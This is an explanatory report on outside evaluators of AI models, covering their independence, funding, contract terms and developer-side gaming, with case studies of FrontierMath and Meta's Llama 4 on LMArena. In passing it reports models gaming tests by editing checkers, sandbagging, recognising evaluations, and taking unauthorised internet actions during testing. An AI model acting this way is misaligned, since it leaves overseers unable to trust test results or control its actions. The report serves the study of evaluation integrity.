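# Independence of Third-Party AI Evaluators, and What They Can Do When Tests Are Gamed

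## What outside evaluators of AI do, and how a test can be gamed

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the models of an AI developer (a company that builds AI models) or reviews its safety practices. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September 2026 report, the head of the nonprofit Fathom put the number of evaluators at a few dozen worldwide. They include nonprofits such as METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete by itself, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. The British and American governments also run institutes that test models before release.

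Developers already test their own models, but the Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, argues that outsiders can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise that a developer lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company in a hurry to release a product has a conflict of interest when it also decides whether the product is safe enough, and that its safety staff can be pressured to sign off early.

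### Testing a model, reviewing a report, inspecting a company

An evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a single test or measurement. The evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or doing things outside the assigned task. Depending on the results, the developer may block certain uses, change the model and test it again, or delay the release.

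OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside teams used their own methods to test, among other things, how long GPT-5 could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers and how well it could attack computer systems. OpenAI also asked biology specialists to try scenarios they had invented and to score how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

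Outside evaluators can also review a developer's own risk report, running few or no tests themselves. Anyone can download and retrain OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the company wanted to know whether a malicious user could make it dangerously skilled at biology or hacking. The retraining experiments needed equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the big developers have, so OpenAI ran them itself. It spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected the rest. A review like this can establish whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, but it is much less likely to uncover an experiment that the developer ran and left out.

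An evaluator can also inspect the company's practices, including who may approve a release, how well the company guards the model against theft, and what happens after an incident. The evidence comes from decision logs, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model cannot replace these inspections, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. They also found that, as of December 2025, outsiders seldom carried out such inspections.

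Some authors want outside evaluation to grow into "frontier AI auditing", with deep access to company secrets and agreed standards to check against. They say it does not yet exist in that form. METR has declined to be called an auditor. It said that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude "audited" based on its early work on them, which it described as informal pilots or research collaborations. "Evaluator" is the safer word for AI, since "auditor" fits accountancy and other fields where the law or a settled profession defines the job.

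### System cards and access

Most of what the public learns about these tests comes from the system card, a report that a developer publishes alongside a model. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the card explains how the testing went, what the model's limits are and where the model could cause problems. The developer writes the card, so it decides how much of an outside evaluator's work to include. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often leave out details of the method and sometimes do not name the evaluator. Some evaluators also publish their own reports in full.

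Anyone can test a released model by using it as a customer would, and most evaluators have no more access than that. An unreleased model runs only on machines the developer controls, so outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access, which no law requires. NPR reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but does not require it, and that six American companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House in September 2026 to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

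Evaluators want early access because findings made before release can still change the release, and because some of the most informative versions of a model are never released. One example is a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. Evaluators can use it to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Some evaluators also need the model's reasoning traces, the text it generates while working toward an answer, because a trace may show that the model has detected the test.

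Evaluators who have permission to test a model may still lack important access. METR reports that in the early GPT-4 work, the testers could not retrain the model for particular tasks and never had the final version, which had improved in ways relevant to the abilities they were testing.

### Independence

Accountancy has the best-developed vocabulary for independence. *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2000, requires auditors to be independent in both fact and appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if their judgement is objective, and independent in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would not conclude that they are incapable of impartial judgement. The rule includes appearance because nobody can observe a state of mind directly. Unreasonable or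 uninformed suspicions do not count against the auditor.

The SEC looks first at whether the auditor and the client have a shared or conflicting interest, and whether the auditor is checking its own work, acting as the client's manager or employee, or arguing the client's case. SEC staff restated these four circumstances in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022).

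None of this binds AI evaluators, but the distinction between actual and apparent independence applies to them too. METR has disclosed that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Those relationships affect how independent the evaluation appears and give readers a reason to ask questions, but they don't show that the report was biased. Conversely, an evaluator with no visible ties can soften a finding to avoid conflict. The accountants' test is also hard to apply to AI evaluations because it assumes an outsider who knows all the relevant facts. Evaluators mostly work for developers under confidential contracts, so outsiders usually don't know those facts.

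An evaluator may be independent of AI companies in funding, access or publication, and can have one kind of independence without the others. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. But in a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship", an incentive that refusing fees does not remove.

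An evaluator could be free of financial pressure and still need the developer's consent to publish. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. But sample contract clauses it published in 2025 require evaluators to submit research for review and get written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

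SecureBio, whose rules build on a shared standard called AEF-1, treats each of these matters separately. It discloses whether it took funding, chooses its own methods and writes its own public report. Developers can read the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. OpenAI offered its clauses only as examples, so they do not show what SecureBio or any other evaluator signed.

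### Gaming by the developer and gaming by the model

A developer games a test when its staff arrange for a better result than the released product, or the company's real practice, deserves. For example, a developer might send an evaluator a model with an extra filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, then sell the model without the filter after it passes.

A model games a test when it exploits a flaw in the test, or behaves differently because it recognises the test, whether or not anyone at the developer wanted it to. For example, if an evaluator asks a model to repair a faulty program and scores the repair with an automatic checker, the model might leave the program broken and edit the checker to report success.

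*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which the deception came from people, such as phones with software that raises performance during well-known speed tests, and HP printers that accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after an update some months later. Tests can also be gamed without anyone planning it. A simulated robot hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping an object, which fooled the people scoring it. A system can game a test without having desires or understanding if it behaves as if it were reasoning about the test.

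OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) names the main ways a test can be gamed. One is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the evaluator did not intend. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results implied that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

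Sandbagging is the opposite tactic. A model deliberately does badly on a test, for example because a high score in biology might block its release. A model can sandbag if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, but this awareness doesn't prove that it did. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning traces contained clear signs of awareness in 52% of those trials and in none of the comparison trials. Its correct answers are evidence that it doesn't sandbag, but weaker evidence than if it hadn't noticed the test.

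A calculation by Kovařík and colleagues shows how much the value of a test depends on the AI being unable to recognize it. Their example is a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means that it would plant security holes in the code it writes. If a misaligned assistant does this at random in 1% of tasks, 1,000 tests without a planted hole lower the chance that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real work and behaves just as a harmless one would in all 1,000, the chance is still 50%.

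An evaluator that reports gaming by the developer is accusing its own client. To support the accusation, it needs evidence about people, such as who chose the version for testing and what they knew, and most of that evidence is in the client's files. If the model itself gamed the test, the finding is about the product. The evaluator can often establish this from its own test records, and the developer has good reason to want to hear it. OpenAI cites both the METR and the Apollo results as examples of useful reporting.

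The line between gaming by a model and gaming by its developer is not fixed, however. Suppose a developer learns that a model earned half its score by editing the checker, but still publishes the full score in the system card. The company is then knowingly showing readers a better result than the model deserves, which moves the case towards gaming by the developer.

SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the questions that have circulated may have been trained on them. That difference in scores alone would not show whether someone added the questions to the training data deliberately or they got in by accident.

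### What an evaluator can do

An evaluator that discovers either kind of gaming can withdraw, report it publicly or say nothing. It can also take intermediate steps, and may take several in turn.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Delivers the result as if the test had been sound | Nothing; the score looks ordinary |
| Private escalation | Takes the evidence to the developer's senior managers or board | Nothing, unless the developer acts on it openly |
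| Report with stated limits | Publishes the result along with the faults in the test | How far to trust the result |
| Full public report | Publishes the gaming itself as a finding, with the evidence | What happened and, if known, who was responsible |
| Silent withdrawal | Ends or declines the work without a public explanation | At most, that an evaluator's name is missing |
| Disclosed withdrawal | Ends or declines the work and publishes the reason | That the evaluator left, and why |

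Evaluators can escalate findings privately and also publish them. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. They also want evaluators to count a refusal of access against the company if it has no good reason for refusing (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditors already do.

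ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a proposal from Canada's federal industry department, calls for evaluators to share at least the purpose and method of the test, the exact model and settings, the caveats and uncertainties, and any conflict of interest. SecureBio goes a little further by committing to say publicly when its access was insufficient and whether any redaction affects its conclusions. It also reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation, but only if protection against harmful use of its tests is poor, and it does not list gaming as a reason.

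Evaluators sometimes stay silent because they are not free to speak. In its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Under one of the sample clauses from OpenAI, the terms of the agreement are confidential. On a plain reading, an evaluator that walked away because of those terms could not say so publicly without OpenAI's permission.

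## Who pays and chooses the evaluators

System cards name some outside evaluators but seldom say who funds them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tries to fill that gap by matching every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations matched, 68% were internal, meaning the developer tested its own model. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

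There are few outside evaluators, the same ones work with different developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. In a field this small, some funders would back several evaluators even if grants were random, so the researchers compared the actual funding pattern with what chance would produce and found that the actual pattern was significantly more concentrated.

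Evaluators' own lists of supporters fit this finding. METR lists two philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among its supporters. Both also support Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds and runs benchmarks (*Our funding*), and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also supports FAR.AI and has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022. That is over 90% of the donations for which Epoch gives a dollar figure, so Epoch would need a new main funder if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

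The study is limited to money that evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch lists donations of $70,000 or more and says it may leave out paid engagements worth less than $30,000. Lists of grants also omit free use of a developer's models. If most of the undisclosed money comes from developers, evaluators depend on them more than the study suggests, but if it comes from many small donors, the funding is less concentrated than it appears.

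### Where the money comes from

METR gets most of its money from donations by foundations, pooled funds and individuals. It also receives money from the British government's AI Security Institute and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and it now refuses money from AI companies' staff as well as from the companies.

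That last rule seems to have tightened. In an undated forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

The companies still let METR use their models for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote that several companies kept up this access even when no evaluation was under way. A company that fell out with METR could therefore make METR's other work more expensive too, by ending this access.

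Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge, and according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome. Outside evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot work on that company's evaluation. The document doesn't list which developers pay or how much.

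Two months later Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had raised money from investors and was setting up a team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. It wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. Apollo could then evaluate a developer that also buys its software, and the 2025 norms have no rule about product sales. Apollo has reserved one board seat, and a second for when the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Philanthropy still pays for part of its research and governance work.

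Irregular is a commercial company that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that it had annual revenue in the millions. According to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, it has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic and also works for governments. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, so Irregular probably charges for its tests, but neither source links a payment to a specific test.

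Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't have to please a paying client, but they still have to ask developers for their unreleased models. UK AISI, the British institute that also supports METR, argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for. It also thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

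The buyers of AI can also pay for the testing, as they do at Vals AI. Vals scores models on the work they produce, using privately held tests. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in their model cards, and that large companies use the results to choose which models to build on. *Vals AI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, explains that the public scores earn little directly, but they attract press coverage and build trust, and customers then pay for private evaluations.

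A company choosing a model wants accurate scores, so Vals would lose business if it overrated a weak one. But Sacra adds that the public scores also build trust with developers, and the old conflict of interest returns to the extent that developers become customers too. Safety tests are also harder to fund this way. A law firm has good reason to pay to learn which model drafts contracts best, but much less reason to pay to learn whether a model would help somebody make a virus, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

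Some proposals would have developers fund evaluations without controlling the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would have a separately governed administrator collect the money and pay evaluators when they reach milestones. The administrator would not see the findings, because knowing them might threaten its impartiality.

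### What OpenAI asks evaluators to sign

The terms OpenAI published in November 2025 give the most detail about a developer's contracts with assessors. OpenAI pays assessors directly, subsidises their use of its models, or does both. All assessors sign non-disclosure agreements so that OpenAI can share private information with them.

The sample clauses define confidential information to include what OpenAI tells the evaluator, the evaluator's own work product, and whatever an unreleased model writes during the tests. A finding that an unreleased model cheated on a test is therefore confidential as soon as the evaluator makes it.

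The clause requiring OpenAI's approval before publication does not limit the company's review to confidentiality and accuracy, and it sets no deadline for a response. A developer acting in good faith might never object on other grounds or delay its answer, but an evaluator with unfavorable findings still has to decide whether to rely on that.

Another excerpt, written for researchers, is less restrictive. Most information stops being confidential after two years, except trade secrets. Researchers may also publish noncommercial findings without approval if the findings come from a generally available version of the technology. An evaluator with a contract like this could repeat a suspicious test on the public model and publish the second result. This would work well if the public model tended to cheat in the same way. But if the developer had supplied a special version for the original test,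 the evaluator would need to publish results from both versions, and those from the special version would still be confidential.

OpenAI lists reports that came out after its review, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier model o1. These show that OpenAI does approve reports, but readers can't tell from them what the review changed or whether OpenAI turned down others.

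### Who invites the evaluator and sets the limits

The developer normally first decides whether to have an outside evaluation at all. The Frontier Model Forum says the right mix of outside assessments depends on how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, how the company will release it, what expertise the company already has and which risks the company is worried about. These criteria are sensible, but the developer applies them, so a company that wrongly believes it understands a risk may see no need for an outside evaluation.

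Evaluators may have a good deal of freedom once a developer invites them. Google DeepMind selected the outside groups that tested an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and paid them for their time, but it let them design their own tests. The groups regularly showed their work to the company's internal teams and received feedback on what to do next.

The developer also decides the conditions under which evaluators can test the model. In the summer of 2026, models that UK AISI and Irregular were testing took actions on the real internet that the testers had not authorised. OpenAI (2026) then said that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Developers have a safety reason to control such requests, because the conditions that reveal most about a dangerous model can also let it do damage. But the same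 control would let a developer refuse a test that it expected to go badly, and outsiders would be unable to tell which reason was behind a refusal.

Evaluators often get very little time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before the model's release, but that it got only four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who holds Apollo's first mission seat, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

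A developer can therefore drop an evaluator without explanation by no longer inviting it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said that evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access, and acknowledged that it did not yet have them.

The public would find it hard to notice if a company stopped sharing its models with METR, because METR's staff can't casually mention it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists confirming that METR does *not* have access to something as an easy mistake for staff to avoid. The rule makes sense, because if staff denied having access whenever that was true, a "no comment" would reveal that METR had access. METR's public list of evaluations, whose newest entry dates from 22 September 2026, includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra, and doesn't include a reason. OpenAI may not have invited METR,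 METR may have been busy, or a report may still be on its way.

Evaluators can work without an invitation by testing models that are already public, as METR did with several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. But their findings then come too late to change the release.

### The pressures towards silence

Refusing the developer's money removes only one of the several reasons an evaluator has to keep quiet about an embarrassing finding or soften its wording.

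An evaluator that charges fees has reason to fear losing them. A ban on payment that depends on the result protects the fee for the current job but does not guarantee the next contract, which matters to a company that relies on evaluations for its income. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that lost one of them as a client could not easily replace it. An evaluator that takes no fees doesn't have this worry, although free use of a company's models has some of the same effect.

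Unpaid evaluators fear losing access at least as much as paid ones do. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies share their private models voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side." METR's $71 million could pay for years of research, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the company doesn't want to share it. Without access, an evaluator also has nothing new to tell the public about that model, so even one that cares only about informing people may let a small matter go to keep its access for a bigger one, and it can use the same reasoning the next time.

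Confidentiality agreements bind both paid and unpaid evaluators, and can lead an evaluator to restrict its staff more than the contract requires. METR tells its employees not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They may make specific points that public information supports, such as that METR measured higher performance in one company's model than in another's. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to a given ability. These rules help METR keep the trust its access depends on, and still let it publish findings. But an employee who thinks a published report was too gentle can say very little about it in public.

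The developer's right to approve the text can soften a report even if the developer never refuses anything, because an evaluator that expects an argument over a sentence may write a milder one. Delay also matters, since a warning published after the release can no longer affect the decision to release. An unpaid evaluator can still be bound by an approval clause.

The prospect of a job at the developer is harder to assess. METR competes with AI companies for the same researchers, and Barnes described the pay at the companies as "skyrocketing". METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, and staff at a nonprofit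 may have more to gain from such a move than well-paid consultants. The pressure is plausible, but none of these facts shows that the hope of a job has changed a finding. It is also hard to write a rule against, because Apollo can take a developer's shareholders off an evaluation but can't check who wants to work for the developer.

Short testing windows also limit what evaluators can report, and working for free doesn't get an evaluator more time. To show that a model cheated, an evaluator has to notice odd results, read the records of what the model did and rerun the test with the loophole closed. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days where they used to get weeks, and that they often share a single capped connection, so they run out of capacity before they finish. An evaluator may therefore suspect cheating but lack the evidence to support the claim. It can disclose how little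 time it had, as SecureBio did, but readers can't tell what it would have found with more.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, involved several of these pressures. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its hundreds of new, unpublished problems, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on FrontierMath to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

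In January 2025 a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, then reported that six of the contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have access to the problems when other companies would not. She said most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. Some objected on practical as well as moral grounds, because they thought they were building a neutral test for everyone and one of the companies taking it had a copy.

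Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and their solutions. A verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training its models on them.

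None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But even if it kept its promise, access to the problems could have raised its score. A developer that never trains on a set of problems can still use them to compare several versions of a model and keep the one that does best. The score will then overstate how well that model handles problems the developer has never seen. Outsiders could not check either possibility. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's result but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

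To address this, Epoch held back the solutions to 50 problems, which allows the same kind of comparison that SecureBio makes with its private questions. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and measured a score of about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result doesn't prove gaming either. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer, and the set of problems had changed since then.

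This case differs from an ordinary paid evaluation because OpenAI paid for the test itself, before there was any result to influence. The harm came mostly from the secrecy. Anyone studying funding through public records in early December 2024 would have found no link between OpenAI and FrontierMath. If the link had been public from the start, the mathematicians could have considered it when deciding whether to contribute, and readers could have decided how much to discount the score.

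Epoch AI now lists OpenAI as its partner in developing the benchmark. It also lists two further FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, an audit of the data and a verifier for a set of open problems. The list also includes Google DeepMind, for an evaluation of its mathematics system on FrontierMath. When Epoch considers a new partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It has also committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, but has set no deadline for doing so. Epoch did eventually disclose OpenAI's sponsorship, but the contributors complained that they heard about it only after they had handed over their problems.

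## Meta's Llama 4 on the LMArena ranking

In April 2025, Meta took second place on LMArena, a popular ranking of AI chatbots, with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in 2026, measures which answers people prefer and doesn't test whether a model is safe. Even so, this is the clearest public case of a developer accused of gaming an outside test, because LMArena later ranked the released version too, and the two results were far apart.

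### How the ranking works

LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor to its website types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. LMArena calls each comparison a battle.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives every AI model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. On the scale familiar from chess, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their battles. Models with equal scores should each win half, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about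 64%.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. But it can only measure what voters prefer. Voters don't have to check whether an answer is correct, so a model can gain votes with a friendlier tone or more attractive formatting.

### What Meta submitted

Meta's entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, and many users assumed that the score belonged to the model Meta was releasing. Researchers then found fine print in Meta's materials that described the entry as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Users who tried the released Maverick noticed that its answers lacked the expressive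 style and emojis of the version on LMArena.

LMArena soon ranked the released version as well, placing it below models that were already months old, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post of 11 April that puts the released version in 32nd place.

Meta said that it experiments with many versions of its models, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But readers could not tell from the name that the freely available model was different. Neowin reports that a Meta executive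 also denied a broader accusation that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher benchmark scores.

Meta partly disclosed the difference, so this case is milder than a secret substitution. But Meta chose the version that was ranked, knew developers would download a different one, and got a much better result than the released product deserved. A reader who saw only the ranking would have had to search Meta's documentation to learn that the two versions differed.

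### How LMArena responded

LMArena responded two days after the release in a public statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy the way it expected developers to, and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena did not accuse Meta of cheating, and it promised to update its rules to prevent further "confusion".

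LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the users' questions, both models' answers and the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Llama 4 consistently gave longer answers in these battles, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Anyone who doubted LMArena's description of the model could check it against the answers. But readers could not tell from the records how many votes the style had won, since voters may also have liked the content.

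LMArena added the released Maverick to the ranking and continued to accept Meta's models. Adding the released version probably helped readers more than banning Meta would have, because it gave them the score they had wanted. LMArena was also better placed to respond than most evaluators of unreleased models. It already had the votes, and anyone could download the released Maverick, so it could make the comparison without asking Meta for access.

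### Choosing the best of many versions

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism. Meta had privately tested many other versions of its models on LMArena before the launch, and LMArena let developers do this without publishing all the scores.

A developer can gain from testing several versions and publishing only the best score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose it tests five versions that each have a true score of 1,200. Each version gets a limited number of votes, so the measured scores vary by chance and come out as 1,188, 1,194, 1,199, 1,205 and 1,214. The developer publishes only the 1,214. A rival that tests a single model with a true score of 1,207, and measures 1,207, ranks lower even though its model is better. Statisticians call this practice best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions.

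In this example, luck produced all of the extra 14 points, so they would tend to disappear as people cast new votes on the winning version. But if the five versions really differ, with true scores from 1,180 to 1,220, the developer will probably pick one that voters prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what readers take the score to mean, because the version that voters like best may be no better than the others at mathematics or programming.

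### The Leaderboard Illusion and LMArena's reply

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private versions, they collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March alone, 10 from Google over the three months, and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included LMArena's separate ranking for models that handle images. These counts are estimates because a model can be wrong about who made it, but LMArena did not dispute the 27 in its written reply.

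Several of the researchers, including Singh, work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the same ranking. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that LMArena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their claims about unfair treatment carefully, but it matters less for the argument about best-of-N selection, which anyone can verify.

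They have more trouble establishing how large the gain is. They simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200. In the summary of their findings, they report that testing 10 versions raised the expected best score by about 100 points, but in the main text they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since testing more versions never lowers the expected best score.

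LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends almost entirely on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning slightly less than 52% of battles.

LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points in either direction, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score roughly 14 points too high. But the figure leaves out the gain from choosing among versions that really differ. LMArena acknowledges this gain and considers it legitimate, because helping developers find the version people like best is part of what it offers.

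Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real ranking. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But best-of-N selection exploits noise, and ranking above four more models could matter to a company announcing a new one. The experiment is too small to show how much a developer with 27 versions would gain.

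LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that no secret rule excluded Cohere, but it doesn't show that smaller developers knew how useful private testing could be. Singh and colleagues suspect that many did not.

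Private testing can also help a developer train its next model, because LMArena shares the conversations from these tests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena's battles. In an experiment, they increased the share of LMArena data used to train a model from zero to 70%, and the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions modelled on LMArena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that human voters would respond the same way. The result still suggests that a developer can train a model for this kind of test, especially since the same training did little to improve performance on other tasks.

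None of this fully explains Maverick's drop in the ranking. Meta's 27 attempts may have helped it find a version that voters liked, but the released model ranked much lower because it was a different model from the experimental version. New votes for the experimental version would not have corrected that difference. LMArena said in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its ranking an unreleased version second.

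### The current rules

LMArena's policy now addresses what happened in April 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, allows only publicly available models on the ranking, with an exception for models about to be released. The developer of such a model must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rule and names Meta AI, Meta's chatbot service, as an example of a service whose models qualify.

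Under these rules, Meta could not have kept second place with a version it never released. A developer could still put a version tuned for voters in its own public chatbot, list that version on the leaderboard, and sell businesses a different one. The April policy also lets the developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The choice of prompt could make the model's answers more appealing without any change to the model. The undated version of the policy does not include that permission.

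Arena has changed less about private testing. Singh and colleagues asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, suggesting three. Arena still lets developers test several versions, with no fixed limit, and shares the results only with the developer, which may withdraw a version during testing. If the developer releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This works well against scores inflated by luck, but the developer can still choose whichever version voters like most.

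### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

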